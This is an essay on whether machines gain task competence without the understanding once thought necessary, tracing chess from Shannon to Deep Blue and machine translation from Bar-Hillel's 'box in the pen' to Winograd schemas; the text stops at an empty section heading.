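# Does task competence arrive without the understanding it was assumed to require?

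## What it means to say that a task requires understanding

In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

People have made predictions like Hofstadter's throughout the history of artificial intelligence. They claim that no system could do a particular task well without a particular kind of understanding. We call this a requirement claim. People have made such claims about translation, Go, essay writing, programming and mathematical proof. Machines now have task competence in all of these, meaning that they reliably produce results that meet the standard by which people judge the task, regardless of what happens inside them. Did they acquire the understanding too, or did they become competent without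 it?

The same reasoning supports a hope about human values. A machine able to run a company or a laboratory could hardly do so, the thought goes, without grasping what people want and what would horrify them, so an understanding of values should arrive with the competence. If the older requirement claims mostly failed, this one looks shakier, though how much shakier depends on how closely it resembles them. (Knowing what people value is also a different thing from caring about it.)

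### Four things people have meant by "understanding"

Much of the argument goes wrong over the word "understanding". In *Has AI Succeeded?*, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2026) gives up on separating it from related terms and uses "Intelligent", with a capital, to cover thinking, understanding, intellect and the rest, but not conscious experience. That suits his subject, how people respond to a machine's output, but it is too coarse for judging whether a task requires understanding, because a machine can have one of these things and lack another.

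Hofstadter meant general intelligence, which is knowledge and reasoning that carry over from one task to many others. An observer can test for this from behaviour alone, by giving the system other tasks. Deep Blue fails this test because it can only play chess.

Other people have used "understanding" to mean knowledge of ordinary facts about objects and people, such as that a dropped glass will break or that a host who keeps yawning would like you to leave. Behaviour can test this too, if nobody could have prepared for the questions. The psychologist Robert French (2000) took this idea about as far as possible in *Peeking behind the screen*, which discusses the Turing test. In that test, proposed by Alan Turing in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. French argued that no computer could pass a rigorous version unless it had experienced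 the world as humans do, because a judge can ask questions that draw on associations people build up over a lifetime without noticing. French's best-known example asks how well the made-up word "Flugblogs" would work as the name of a breakfast cereal.

In a third, narrower sense, understanding chess or a city's streets may just mean having a world model, an internal representation of the domain's structure that the system uses to predict or choose. Behaviour is only indirect evidence of such a model. A system with a good model should cope with situations it has never met, while one that relies on surface patterns should fail in odd ways, so testers can learn a lot by looking for those failures. But two systems could give the same answers by different means, so testers eventually have to examine the systems' internals.

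The last sense of understanding is the conscious grasp of meaning, which you have when you follow a sentence in your own language and lack when you hear one in a language you don't know. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad complains that Turing neglected this sense. He argues that we can observe what a machine does, but thinking is an internal state with a felt quality that only introspection can reach. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), gives behaviour a little more weight. He says impressive general abilities give some limited reason to take the hypothesis of consciousness seriously, though knowing how engineers trained the system may undermine even that. On either view, a machine's success at a task can't show whether the task needs understanding in this sense.

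### "AI-complete"

Computer scientists call a problem AI-complete if only a system with human-level general intelligence could solve it. Tasks usually thought to be AI-complete include computer vision, machine translation and coping with the unexpected in any real-world job. The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with "NP-complete", according to *AI-Complete* (Alex_Altair and Costanza R, 2012).

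The term "AI-complete" takes some of its authority from the analogy with NP-completeness. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in the class can be quickly converted into it, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving them all. Erik Mueller's 1987 dissertation on daydreaming applied the same idea to AI. It counted daydreaming as one more AI-complete problem and claimed that if you could solve any one of these problems, you could solve all the others.

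Under Roman Yampolskiy's formal definition, a problem is AI-complete if a human could solve it and if some algorithm, running in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, converts every other AI problem into it. Complexity theorists call a problem NP-complete after producing this kind of conversion, but nobody has produced one that turns a good translation program into a good driver. Calling translation AI-complete is therefore a conjecture by Yampolskiy's standard. Alex_Altair and Costanza R note that in practice people mostly use the term to convey that a problem seems very hard.

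The conversion looks fairly plausible for one task, open-ended conversation. A judge can type in any problem that can be put into words and ask for the answer. Yampolskiy therefore proposed the Turing test as the defining case of AI-completeness.

### The quick-probe assumption

Long before computers, Descartes thought that no machine could arrange words to give a meaningful answer to whatever anyone said to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* suggests that he would therefore have accepted Turing's test as a good one.

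The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the argument its modern form in a 1985 essay, republished as Dennett (2004), *Can Machines Think?*. A conversation of an hour or so covers very little ground, but Dennett treated it as evidence of what a machine could do the rest of the time. He relied on what he called the quick-probe assumption, that nothing could win Turing's game without also being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things. Turing himself compared the game to an oral examination. The examiner asks twenty questions out of thousands, and the candidate can't know which twenty, so somebody who has learned a few answers "parrot fashion" soon fails.

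Dennett illustrated this with a test for great cities, whose criteria included being able to hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and watch professional sport on any given day. The test works because places that offer these things nearly always have theatres, libraries and restaurants too, not because these things themselves make a city great. It stops working if a small town hires musicians and rents a Rembrandt in order to pass.

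How safely we can assume that conversation requires understanding depends on who is asking the questions. Dennett thought the unrestricted Turing test so demanding that no computer was ever likely to pass it. *Turing Tests* (Firschein, 1986), a report to a computing mailing list, records his complaint that weakened versions were everywhere. Much later, Dennett distinguished "friendly conversation" from "aggressive probing". ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychotherapist of the 1960s, shows why the distinction matters. It spotted keywords and turned them into stock questions, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. But it rarely held up for long when someone set out to explore its limits.

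The Turing test also has the problem illustrated by the small town's Rembrandt. A blog post, *The flawed Turing test*, pointed out that builders with enormous amounts of data might optimise a system for conversation itself. The system could take long and tedious effort to unmask and still be good at nothing except chatter; if asked for a plan, it would offer one that sounds fine and fails. The post suggested varying the tests and keeping them secret from the designers. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), which reports Turing tests on recent systems, makes the related point that the game directly measures whether something seems human, and its judges often went by style and personality.

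Every claim that a task requires some ability implies that doing the task is proof of that ability. If nobody can play great chess without general intelligence, then a great game of chess is proof of general intelligence, and you need no other test. Dennett's quick-probe assumption is the same inference applied to conversation, and a machine could likewise surprise us by conversing well without general intelligence.

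### Block's lookup table and Searle's room

Philosophers have tried to refute that inference by imagining machines that converse perfectly and understand nothing. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes one in detail. The number of sentence sequences that people could type in an hour is huge but finite. From these, a team of programmers picks out and stores all the sequences that read as conversations in which one party answers sensibly (Block suggests they imagine the replies of an Aunt Bertha). When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the next line. When the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on until the hour is up.

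This machine would give sensible answers to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any good pun it makes is one a programmer already thought of. Block compares it to a man called Jones who plays two grandmasters at once, one as White and one as Black, by relaying each one's moves to the other. Jones's moves are brilliant, but we can't judge his own ability from them because the grandmasters chose them.

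The main reply is that the machine would need too much memory to be built. Block does the arithmetic himself, starting from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. If only 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and an hour's conversation runs to 100 sentences, the machine needs (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, stored conversations. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ particles. The required memory grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, and *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) estimates that even an extremely large machine could converse from memory alone for less than a minute.

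Block is not persuaded, because his target was a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says, and a counterexample to a definition only has to be logically possible. One could amend the definition to require responding sensibly without exponentially growing resources, but Block answers that doing so concedes that what happens inside the machine matters. The philosopher Paweł Łupkowski objects in *Straw Man Fallacy of the Complete Conversation System Claim* (2024) that Turing never offered this definition. In a 1952 broadcast, Turing proposed calling machines that passed his test "Grade A" machines to avoid begging the question of whether they think.

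Block seems to be right about the definition, but claims that a task requires understanding are about machines that somebody might actually build. A real machine that talks sensibly for an hour has to work out at least some of its replies, because there are too many possible conversations to store. That rules out a pure lookup table, but it leaves many other designs that fall short of a mind. Block also suggested a hybrid that combines a modest stock of stored conversations with ELIZA's tricks, and pointed out that it would only have to match real people, who get bored, misread questions and ramble.

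The philosopher John Searle gave the other classic counterexample a year earlier, in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He uses the rules to choose which symbols to hand out in response to the ones coming in, going by their shapes alone. With good enough rules, the people outside can't distinguish his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding, since a computer running a program only follows rules of this sort.

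Most critics begin with what Searle called the systems reply. They argue that the man in the room is only one component, and that any understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and stored symbols, just as no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system is inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say his head would then contain two systems, one of which understands Chinese but can't pass that understanding to the other, and the debate has moved little since.

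In the Chinese room argument, Searle grants from the start that the machine gives perfect answers. He is arguing about conscious grasp of meaning, or something very near it, and he doesn't predict that the machine will fail at any task. So Deep Blue's victory didn't count against his argument, and a flawless machine translation of *War and Peace* wouldn't either.

### What a large language model is

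The systems that now converse, translate and write programs are mostly large language models, which don't closely resemble either of these inventions. A large language model is a neural network trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions. The network is a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers feed it a stretch of text split into tokens, which are words and pieces of words. The calculation gives a probability for every token that might come next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters so that the token that did come next gets a slightly higher probability, and repeats this across a large part of everything people have put online. To write, the program picks a token from the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

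A network at this stage continues whatever you give it, and may well follow a question with more questions. So engineers train it further on sample answers, people's judgements about which of two replies is better, and problems whose solutions a program can check.

Rapaport repeats a common nickname for all this, "super-autocomplete", which accurately describes what the training rewards. It doesn't specify what the network has come to compute in order to predict well, and predicting the last line of a proof is a different sort of problem from predicting the word after "Happy New". Calling the output nothing but statistical prediction doesn't help either, since, as Rapaport observes, one could equally say that human thought is nothing but neurons firing.

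Block's worry still applies in a new form, although no programmer wrote the model's puns in advance and the model is far too small to hold a table of conversations. The model was trained on an enormous amount of text by people who understood what they were writing about, and any particular good answer might be borrowed from one of them, as Jones's moves were.

### Three fates of a requirement claim

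A claim that a task requires a certain understanding can have three outcomes. If someone finds a narrow method that does the task without that understanding, the claim was false. If the system that eventually does the task turns out to have much of that understanding, the result fits the claim but doesn't prove it, since a narrow method could still turn up later. If no system does the task, we learn little about whether the claim is true.

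A system can have understanding in one sense of the word and lack it in another. For example, a translation program might have a good deal of knowledge about the world but no conscious grasp of anything. Each claim that a task requires understanding has to be tested against the kind of understanding its author named at the time. Otherwise, once a machine succeeds at the task, people may be tempted to decide that it never needed understanding, or that whatever the machine has is what everyone meant by the word.

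The hope about values depends on the second outcome, in which understanding comes with competence. The pessimists fear, roughly, a narrow method that could run a company without any grasp of what people want.

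## Chess, 1950 to 1997

Chess is the clearest case of a narrow method succeeding at something that people thought required a mind. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the engineer Claude Shannon (1950) recommended the game as a first problem for the new computers, partly because its rules and goal are precise and partly because people generally believed that skilful play required thinking. If a program succeeded, he wrote, we would have to either admit that thinking could be mechanised or narrow what we mean by "thinking".

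### Why a champion seemed to need a mind

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written one of the first chess programs, went further than Shannon. They wrote in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. This makes sense if the builders must first work out how good players think, which was the approach the three of them took.

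The Dutch chess master and psychologist Adriaan de Groot had already asked players to talk aloud while they chose a move. Hoekenga (2007) recounts in *Mind over Machine* that the masters and grandmasters considered no more possibilities than the players just below them, but they went straight to the good ones. Shannon describes one session in which a master looked at only 44 positions in all.

Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion, argued that programs would never match the best human players without this ability to recognize a position as a familiar kind and know what that kind requires. He convinced his friend Douglas Hofstadter, who made his prediction about chess in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). The generally intelligent program Hofstadter imagined would be as temperamental as a person, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

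Garry Kasparov made an even bolder claim in 1989, after beating one of Deep Blue's predecessors in two games. He said a computer that could beat the world champion could also read the best books, write the best plays and know everything about history, literature and people, and that such a computer was impossible.

The psychologists had good evidence, but only about people. Extending it to every possible chess player requires assuming that there is only one way to play well, and there was little support for that assumption beyond the weakness of chess programs at the time.

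Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, which was thirty years too early. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and in 1978 he won. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts couldn't agree in 1984 on whether a machine would ever defeat the top human player. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had a reputation for saying that computers would never play good chess, but he told Hoekenga that he had only been listing what they couldn't do at the time.

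### How Deep Blue chose a move

In principle, a computer could play perfect chess by following every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game. These sequences form a game tree, in which each legal move is a branch to a new position. But Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ sequences, so a machine checking a million a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. He also considered a dictionary that lists the right move for every position, much like the table of conversations Ned Block later imagined, but it would need about 10⁴³ entries.

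A practical program therefore looks a limited distance ahead and then estimates who is winning. The formula for the estimate is called an evaluation function. Shannon's example comes to this:

score = material − 0.5 × weak pawns + 0.1 × mobility

Each term is White's figure minus Black's. For material, a queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. A pawn is weak if it is doubled, backward or isolated, and mobility is the number of legal moves a side has. If White is a knight ahead but has one more isolated pawn than Black and five fewer legal moves, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2. A king counts 200, so checkmate outweighs everything else.

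To choose a move, the program assumes that each side will play whatever is best for it by this measure. Shannon illustrated this procedure, called minimax, with a position in which White has three possible moves, A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each. The program scores the nine resulting positions. Black will pick the reply with the lowest score, which is +1 after A, −7 after B and −6 after C. White therefore plays A, which guarantees at least +1. When the program looks further ahead, it works back from the final positions one player's turn at a time, taking the lowest score where Black chooses and the highest where White does.

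Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer with much less work. Suppose the program has found that A is worth +1 and has started on B. If the first reply to B scores −7, the program can abandon B. Black already has a way to make B worse than A, so the other two replies can't change White's choice. If the first reply to C scores −6, the program can abandon C as well, having scored five positions instead of nine.

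The saving grows rapidly with depth. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking eight half-moves ahead gives 35⁸ lines, or about 2.25 trillion. To be sure of the best move, the program needs only two groups of these lines. In the first, White always plays its best move and Black tries every move, which shows how much White can guarantee. In the second, Black always plays its best move and White tries every move, which shows that White can't get more. Only one side branches in each group, and it has four turns, so each group contains 35⁴ lines, or about 1.5 million. One line belongs to both groups, so the minimum is 2 × 35⁴ − 1, or about 3 million.

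A program gets near this minimum only if it tends to try the best moves first. Deep Blue's chips helped by generating captures before other moves.

Shannon thought that a program examining every line to a fixed depth would be slow and weak. He preferred one that followed only promising moves, more or less as the chess masters de Groot studied did, and for years most programmers agreed with him. But in the 1960s a Moscow program that searched every line beat a selective one from MIT in a nine-month match by telegraph. By 1980 Belle, a Bell Laboratories machine with special chess circuits, could examine 160,000 positions a second. Tony Marsland wrote in *Computer Chess and Search* (1991) that Belle's win in a championship playoff was perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of knowledge. He added that AI researchers were still reluctant to accept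 this.

In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999), Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's predecessor as a graduate student, recalls wanting to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. Deep Blue came close to being that machine, with 480 custom chess chips spread over 30 processors. One processor searched the first few half-moves of the tree and passed the resulting positions to the others, which searched a little further and left the last few half-moves to the chips.

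*Deep Blue* (2002), by Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Hsu, gives an average speed of 126 million positions a second during the 1997 match, well below the usually quoted 200 million. At that rate, scoring 2.25 trillion positions would take about five hours, and scoring 3 million a fortieth of a second. With roughly three minutes for each move, Deep Blue could examine more than 20 billion positions, compared with the 44 that de Groot's master looked at.

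Deep Blue also contained much human chess knowledge. Its evaluation function weighed up to 8,000 features, most of which the team programmed by hand with advice from grandmasters. A rook on an open file scored more than a rook behind an enemy pawn, and the second rook scored even less if another piece guarded the pawn. Deep Blue had an opening book of 4,000 positions and a database of perfect play for endings with five or fewer pieces, though it never needed the database against Kasparov. Some of its good judgement therefore came from people, as it does for Block's Jones, who relays grandmasters' moves, but no grandmaster chose Deep Blue's moves during the game.

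### The matches of 1996 and 1997

Kasparov first played Deep Blue in Philadelphia in February 1996. Deep Blue won the opening game, but Kasparov changed his style and won the match 4–2.

The Deep Blue team was modest about what it had built. Its manager, Chung-Jen Tan, told the journalist John Horgan in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* that the project was "not AI", because programmers had got much better results once they treated chess as a problem of pure computation. Hoane said that techniques meant to mimic human judgement had "failed miserably". Campbell didn't believe chess had any bearing on whether computers could think.

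The rematch took place in New York in May 1997. Kasparov won the first game and planned to keep playing in an "anticomputer" style, building slow, roundabout attacks that a machine with no long-term plan would not stop. In the second game he offered a pawn, expecting Deep Blue to take it. The machine declined it and continued its own attack, and Kasparov eventually resigned. The next day, fans following the match online showed that he could have drawn.

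The computer's play had looked so human to Kasparov that he suspected someone was helping it, though no real evidence of this appeared. The next three games were draws. In the sixth he tried an opening he hadn't used since 1982, probably to escape the computer's preparation. He made a move out of order on his seventh turn and resigned after Deep Blue's nineteenth move, losing the match 3½–2½.

Six games are too few to prove that Deep Blue was the better player, especially since Kasparov resigned one of them in a position he could have drawn, but later programs have become far stronger than any human. In the second game, Kasparov, one of the best players in history, saw strategic restraint and inferred that there was human judgement behind it, although as far as anyone has shown, the moves came from a search. A judge in the Turing test makes the same kind of inference.

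### "What is checkmate?"

Between the two matches, the computer scientist Ernest Davis revisited Hofstadter's prediction in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. He remembered finding it far-fetched even in 1979, and he thought events had already disproved it. Deep Blue could beat almost anyone, but it couldn't say what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Davis wrote that all it could do was "generate a next move of extraordinary quality".

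Deep Blue's programmers had not equipped it to use English, so criticizing it for failing to answer questions in English is a little unfair. It also had a world model of a sort, because they had built in the rules of chess. It used these rules to work out the consequences of moves, so it could always detect checkmate.

A beginner can work out that a bishop never moves to a square of a different colour, because it moves diagonally and all the squares on a diagonal are the same colour. Deep Blue could generate billions of positions consistent with this rule, but it had no way to infer from them a rule about all positions.

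Davis nevertheless thought that Hofstadter was right about something deeper. He reads the main theme of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* as the power to step outside a system and reason about it from a higher level. Kasparov had just won this way, by finding Deep Blue's weaknesses and adjusting his play. Davis accepted that a later program might overcome this advantage within a chess match, but he still held that a reasoner who can abstract is immeasurably more creative and adaptable than one who can't.

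In the 1997 rematch, Kasparov's adjustments failed. IBM's programmers, rather than Deep Blue itself, had also stepped back between the matches, improving the machine and choosing openings with Kasparov in mind. Davis's general point still holds, and Deep Blue's uselessness at everything except chess tends to support it. But Davis was talking about what abstraction is good for, which is a different question from Hofstadter's prediction about what it takes to win at chess.

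### Was it only brute force?

After the 1997 match, many commentators said that Deep Blue showed no intelligence because it only searched blindly through millions of moves. The computer scientist Drew McDermott thought this was a bad argument in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997). A year earlier, he had told his students that computers wouldn't challenge the best humans for many years.

The argument assumes that intelligent behaviour has to come from intelligent steps. McDermott replied that any worthwhile explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that aren't intelligent, and that a single neuron seems no more intelligent than a chess chip. Grandmasters may be sure that they don't search as Deep Blue does, and he suspected they were right, but they are unaware of most of what their brains do.

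Suppose a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the board with 10,000 positions studied in the past. The grandmaster notices only that the right position comes to mind, and we call this insight. If we saw a computer do the same thing by going through all 10,000, we would call it blind.

McDermott concluded that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. He was willing to call Deep Blue "a little bit" intelligent. It lacked breadth, since it couldn't recognise a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won.

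Simon had taken a similar view in a New York Times article of February 1996, which The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He admitted that he hadn't expected brute force to bring computers level with people, but he said Deep Blue was thinking because it also discarded useless possibilities, as people do. The likeness is loose, because alpha-beta pruning drops a line only when that line can't affect the answer, while a grandmaster drops lines that look unpromising and is sometimes wrong. John Searle, in the same article, compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator and insisted that human intelligence requires consciousness.

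McDermott seems right that blind steps don't rule out thinking, but they don't establish it either, since a payroll program also consists of blind steps. The outcome of this argument doesn't affect Hofstadter's prediction, because he had said that the program would be generally intelligent, and nobody on either side believed that Deep Blue was.

### What the match refuted

Hofstadter had changed his mind before the rematch. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said in the 1996 article. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He said Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess, "the way you can fly without flapping your wings".

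McDermott used almost the same image a year later to make the opposite point. He compared thinking to flying, and argued that Deep Blue thinks in its own way. Hofstadter had compared playing chess to flying, with thinking as the flapping that turned out to be unnecessary. Shannon had foreseen both responses in 1950.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter had treated chess as a creative pursuit comparable to music and literature, but he later said that music and writing needed a soul and chess didn't. In 2014 he told a group of Google engineers that his prediction about chess had been "dead wrong".

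The match refuted the claim that a program which only plays chess can't beat the best human players. It also refuted Kasparov's claim about books and plays, and Hearst's claim that a program would need a general ability to recognise patterns and abstract concepts. Deep Blue used thousands of fixed features that people had chosen for it, and could not form new ones. De Groot's findings about human players still stand, because a person could not play well by trying to examine billions of positions. The match also doesn't show that a chess program has to lack concepts. AlphaZero, which learned the game by playing against itself, was later found to have learned some of the concepts that people use.

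Deep Blue's method also depended on two features of chess that translation lacks. The rules are exact, so a program can work out the result of any move without error, and a fairly simple formula gives a rough idea of who is ahead.

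## Translation, 1949 to 2026

Translation has no exact rules for which sentence is correct, and no simple formula scores a half-finished translation the way Deep Blue scored a chess position. The pioneers of machine translation hoped that the neighbouring words would be enough to show what a word meant. In a 1949 memorandum that helped start the field, the mathematician Warren Weaver argued that a reader who could see enough words on either side of an ambiguous word would know its meaning. The practical question, he wrote, was how many words were needed.

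In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel replied that this was true only of intelligent readers, for whom the author had written. Weaver had assumed without argument that it was also true of computers.

### "The box was in the pen"

In Bar-Hillel's example, Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and anyone who knows English well chooses the second meaning without noticing the ambiguity. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program would enable a computer to do the same.

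Grammar doesn't show which meaning of "pen" is intended, because both are nouns and fit equally well. Readers choose correctly because they know roughly how big things are. A toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen, so the author means a playpen, unless this is a fairy tale or a dream. More context won't help a machine that lacks this knowledge, because authors rarely mention that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens.

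Knowing which words tend to go together is also not enough. "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words, so a program that connects "pen" with "inkstand" will choose the writing pen for both, which is right only for the first.

When Bar-Hillel tried this argument on colleagues, they first asked why nobody could simply give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that the machine would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". One difficulty is that people know infinitely many facts. If you know that a room contains exactly eight chairs, you also know that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on forever. You infer these facts when you need them instead of memorising them, and in 1960 nobody had a serious proposal for getting a machine to make such inferences when a person would.

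The argument is that translating as well as a qualified human requires knowledge of ordinary facts (the second sense of "understanding" described earlier), and that machines would not have this knowledge in the foreseeable future. The claim about what translation requires could be true even if the prediction about machines turned out false.

Bar-Hillel admitted he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and was ready to believe that a whole scientific article might not contain one. But as long as they turn up sometimes, he argued, a machine's output needs a human post-editor to reach a professional standard. He wanted researchers to accept this and build useful tools that combine human and machine work. He also warned them that resolving most of the ambiguities would not mean the job was nearly finished, because the last 20% would take many times the effort of the first 80%, and a few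 per cent would stay out of reach.

Bar-Hillel (1962) was more pessimistic than he had been two years earlier. He thought it "quite certain" that fully automatic translation would never approach the quality of qualified translators, even on scientific texts. Oettinger (1963), another early researcher in the field, broadly agreed with his critique.

### Translation by counting

For the next few decades, most builders of translation systems wrote dictionaries and grammar rules by hand. Around 1990 a group at IBM tried an approach closer to Weaver's idea, in which a computer learned from the statistics of existing translations. Bar-Hillel would probably have doubted it. His survey *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), which included his demonstration as an appendix, has a section criticising the "overestimation of statistics".

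Call the sentence to be translated f and a possible translation e. The program chooses the e that maximises

P(e) × P(f given e)

The first term is the probability that someone writing in the target language would produce e. The second is the probability that e, if translated back, would give f. The goal is to find the most probable e given f. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of e given f equals P(e) × P(f given e) ÷ P(f), and P(f) is the same for every candidate, so the program can ignore it.

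Going backwards helps because it splits the job in two. The program estimates P(e) from ordinary text in the target language by counting how often each word follows the one or two before it, which filters out garbled sentences. It estimates P(f given e) from documents that exist in both languages, such as the proceedings of the Canadian parliament. It starts with no information about which words correspond, then gradually raises the probability of pairs that often appear in matching sentences.

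Suppose such a program has to put Bar-Hillel's sentence into French. A writing pen is a *stylo*. A playpen is a *parc*, which is also the French for a park. The probabilities here are invented:

| Candidate e | P(e) | P(f given e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| La boîte était dans le stylo | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.4 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| La boîte était dans le parc | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.02 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The 0.02 is low because *parc* usually corresponds to "park" in English. Even so, the second product is two and a half times the first, so the program correctly chooses *parc*. It does so because "dans le parc" is a common phrase in French, nearly always in sentences about parks. The program uses no information about toy boxes or their sizes. If we change 0.02 to 0.005, the second product drops to 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and the program wrongly chooses the word for a ballpoint pen.

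Google Translate launched in 2006 and worked roughly this way for its first ten years, though it matched whole phrases as well as single words. It had nothing like Bar-Hillel's encyclopedia, and its output was often clumsy, but people could use it to get the gist of a foreign web page.

### Neural translation and Hofstadter's complaint

In 2016 Google began to replace this method with a neural network. The network learns from pairs of sentences, as the statistical programs did, but it estimates the probability of the translation directly, one word at a time:

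P(e given f) = P(first word given f) × P(second word given f and the first word) × …

The network first turns each word of the original into a list of numbers, then adjusts those numbers based on the other words, so "pen" gets different numbers in a sentence about toys than in one about ink. Word order also affects the numbers, so the network can at least distinguish Bar-Hillel's two inkstand sentences. Training works much as it does for a large language model, except that these early networks were trained only on translations and learned to predict the human translator's next word.

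The results were much more fluent, but Douglas Hofstadter, who had been wrong about chess, argued in *The Atlantic* in January 2018 that they were still shallow. The blog post *Douglas Hofstadter on the limitations of machine translation* (2018) quotes one of his tests, which describes a couple who have two of everything, including "his car and her car". In French, the word for "his" or "her" agrees with the thing owned, not the owner, so both cars are *sa voiture*. Google Translate wrote "sa voiture et sa voiture", which doesn't show whose car is whose. A French writer would see the problem and add *à lui* and *à elle*.

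This failure differs from the one with the pen. The English is unambiguous, and each half of the French correctly translates its half of the original. To notice the error, you have to see that the point of the sentence is the contrast between the two owners.

Hofstadter also tested the machine on a memoir by the playwright Yang Jiang, written in lively, educated Chinese that he didn't consider especially difficult. *South Study Walking* (Hofstadter, 2018) sets the machine's version beside his own. The phrase translates word for word the title held by a scholar who attended the emperor in his Southern Study.

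Paper Republic's *Douglas Hofstadter on Machine Translation* quotes Hofstadter's account of how he translates. He reads until the ideas are "sloshing back and forth" in his mind and stirring up related ideas, and only then looks for a natural way to express them in the other language. The account is good evidence of how Hofstadter works, but, as with de Groot's chess masters, it doesn't by itself show that every good translator must work this way.

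Critics accepted more of Hofstadter's evidence than of his conclusions. *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018) agrees that Google Translate usually fell short of even good human translators, but says he was badly wrong about AI. *Don't blame Google Translate*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, says his complaint amounts to the program not translating as well as he did. Bar-Hillel had set roughly the same high standard.

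### The trophy and the suitcase

By then researchers had a tidier test of the kind of knowledge Bar-Hillel had in mind. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a set of puzzles called Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, who had published an early example. In the best-known one, the task is to work out what "it" refers to in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase.

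A translator putting this puzzle into French has to choose between *il* and *elle* for "it", because *trophée* is masculine and *valise* is feminine. As with the toy box, the right choice depends on which object fits inside the other.

Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two and have opposite answers. Levesque hoped this would defeat programs that relied on word statistics. Trophies and suitcases can both be big or small, so counting how often the words occur together is almost no help, and a program that always prefers "trophy" gets exactly half the answers right. Bar-Hillel's two inkstand sentences work the same way, but the schemas also produce a definite score.

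For several years, no system did better than chance on the schemas. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first to do so scored 57.1% on the original 285 examples in 2018. A year later, a language model called RoBERTa scored 90.1%, about the same as a person.

RoBERTa had learned to fill in missing words in a huge amount of text, and researchers then trained it further on many similar puzzles. A model of this type can answer by trying each noun in place of the pronoun and choosing the one that makes the sentence more probable. This method is also statistical, but it takes the whole sentence into account, and Levesque's design protected much less against it.

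In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Kocijan, Ernest Davis (who also reviewed Hofstadter's chess prediction) and colleagues consider the challenge defeated. They attribute the success to large pretrained models with extra training on this type of problem, and they describe the schemas only as sentences that "seem to require" commonsense knowledge. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* says more bluntly that the test had weaknesses a system could exploit without human-level intelligence.

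That seems right about human-level intelligence, which RoBERTa plainly lacked. It is harder to say whether it had picked up some real knowledge of sizes. The extra training is a reason for suspicion, because a system that has practised on thousands of such puzzles resembles Dennett's small town that rents a Rembrandt. But the pairs were designed to cancel out the obvious shortcuts, and you would also expect a system that knew a fair amount about what fits in what to score roughly 90% on them.

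### Who translates best now

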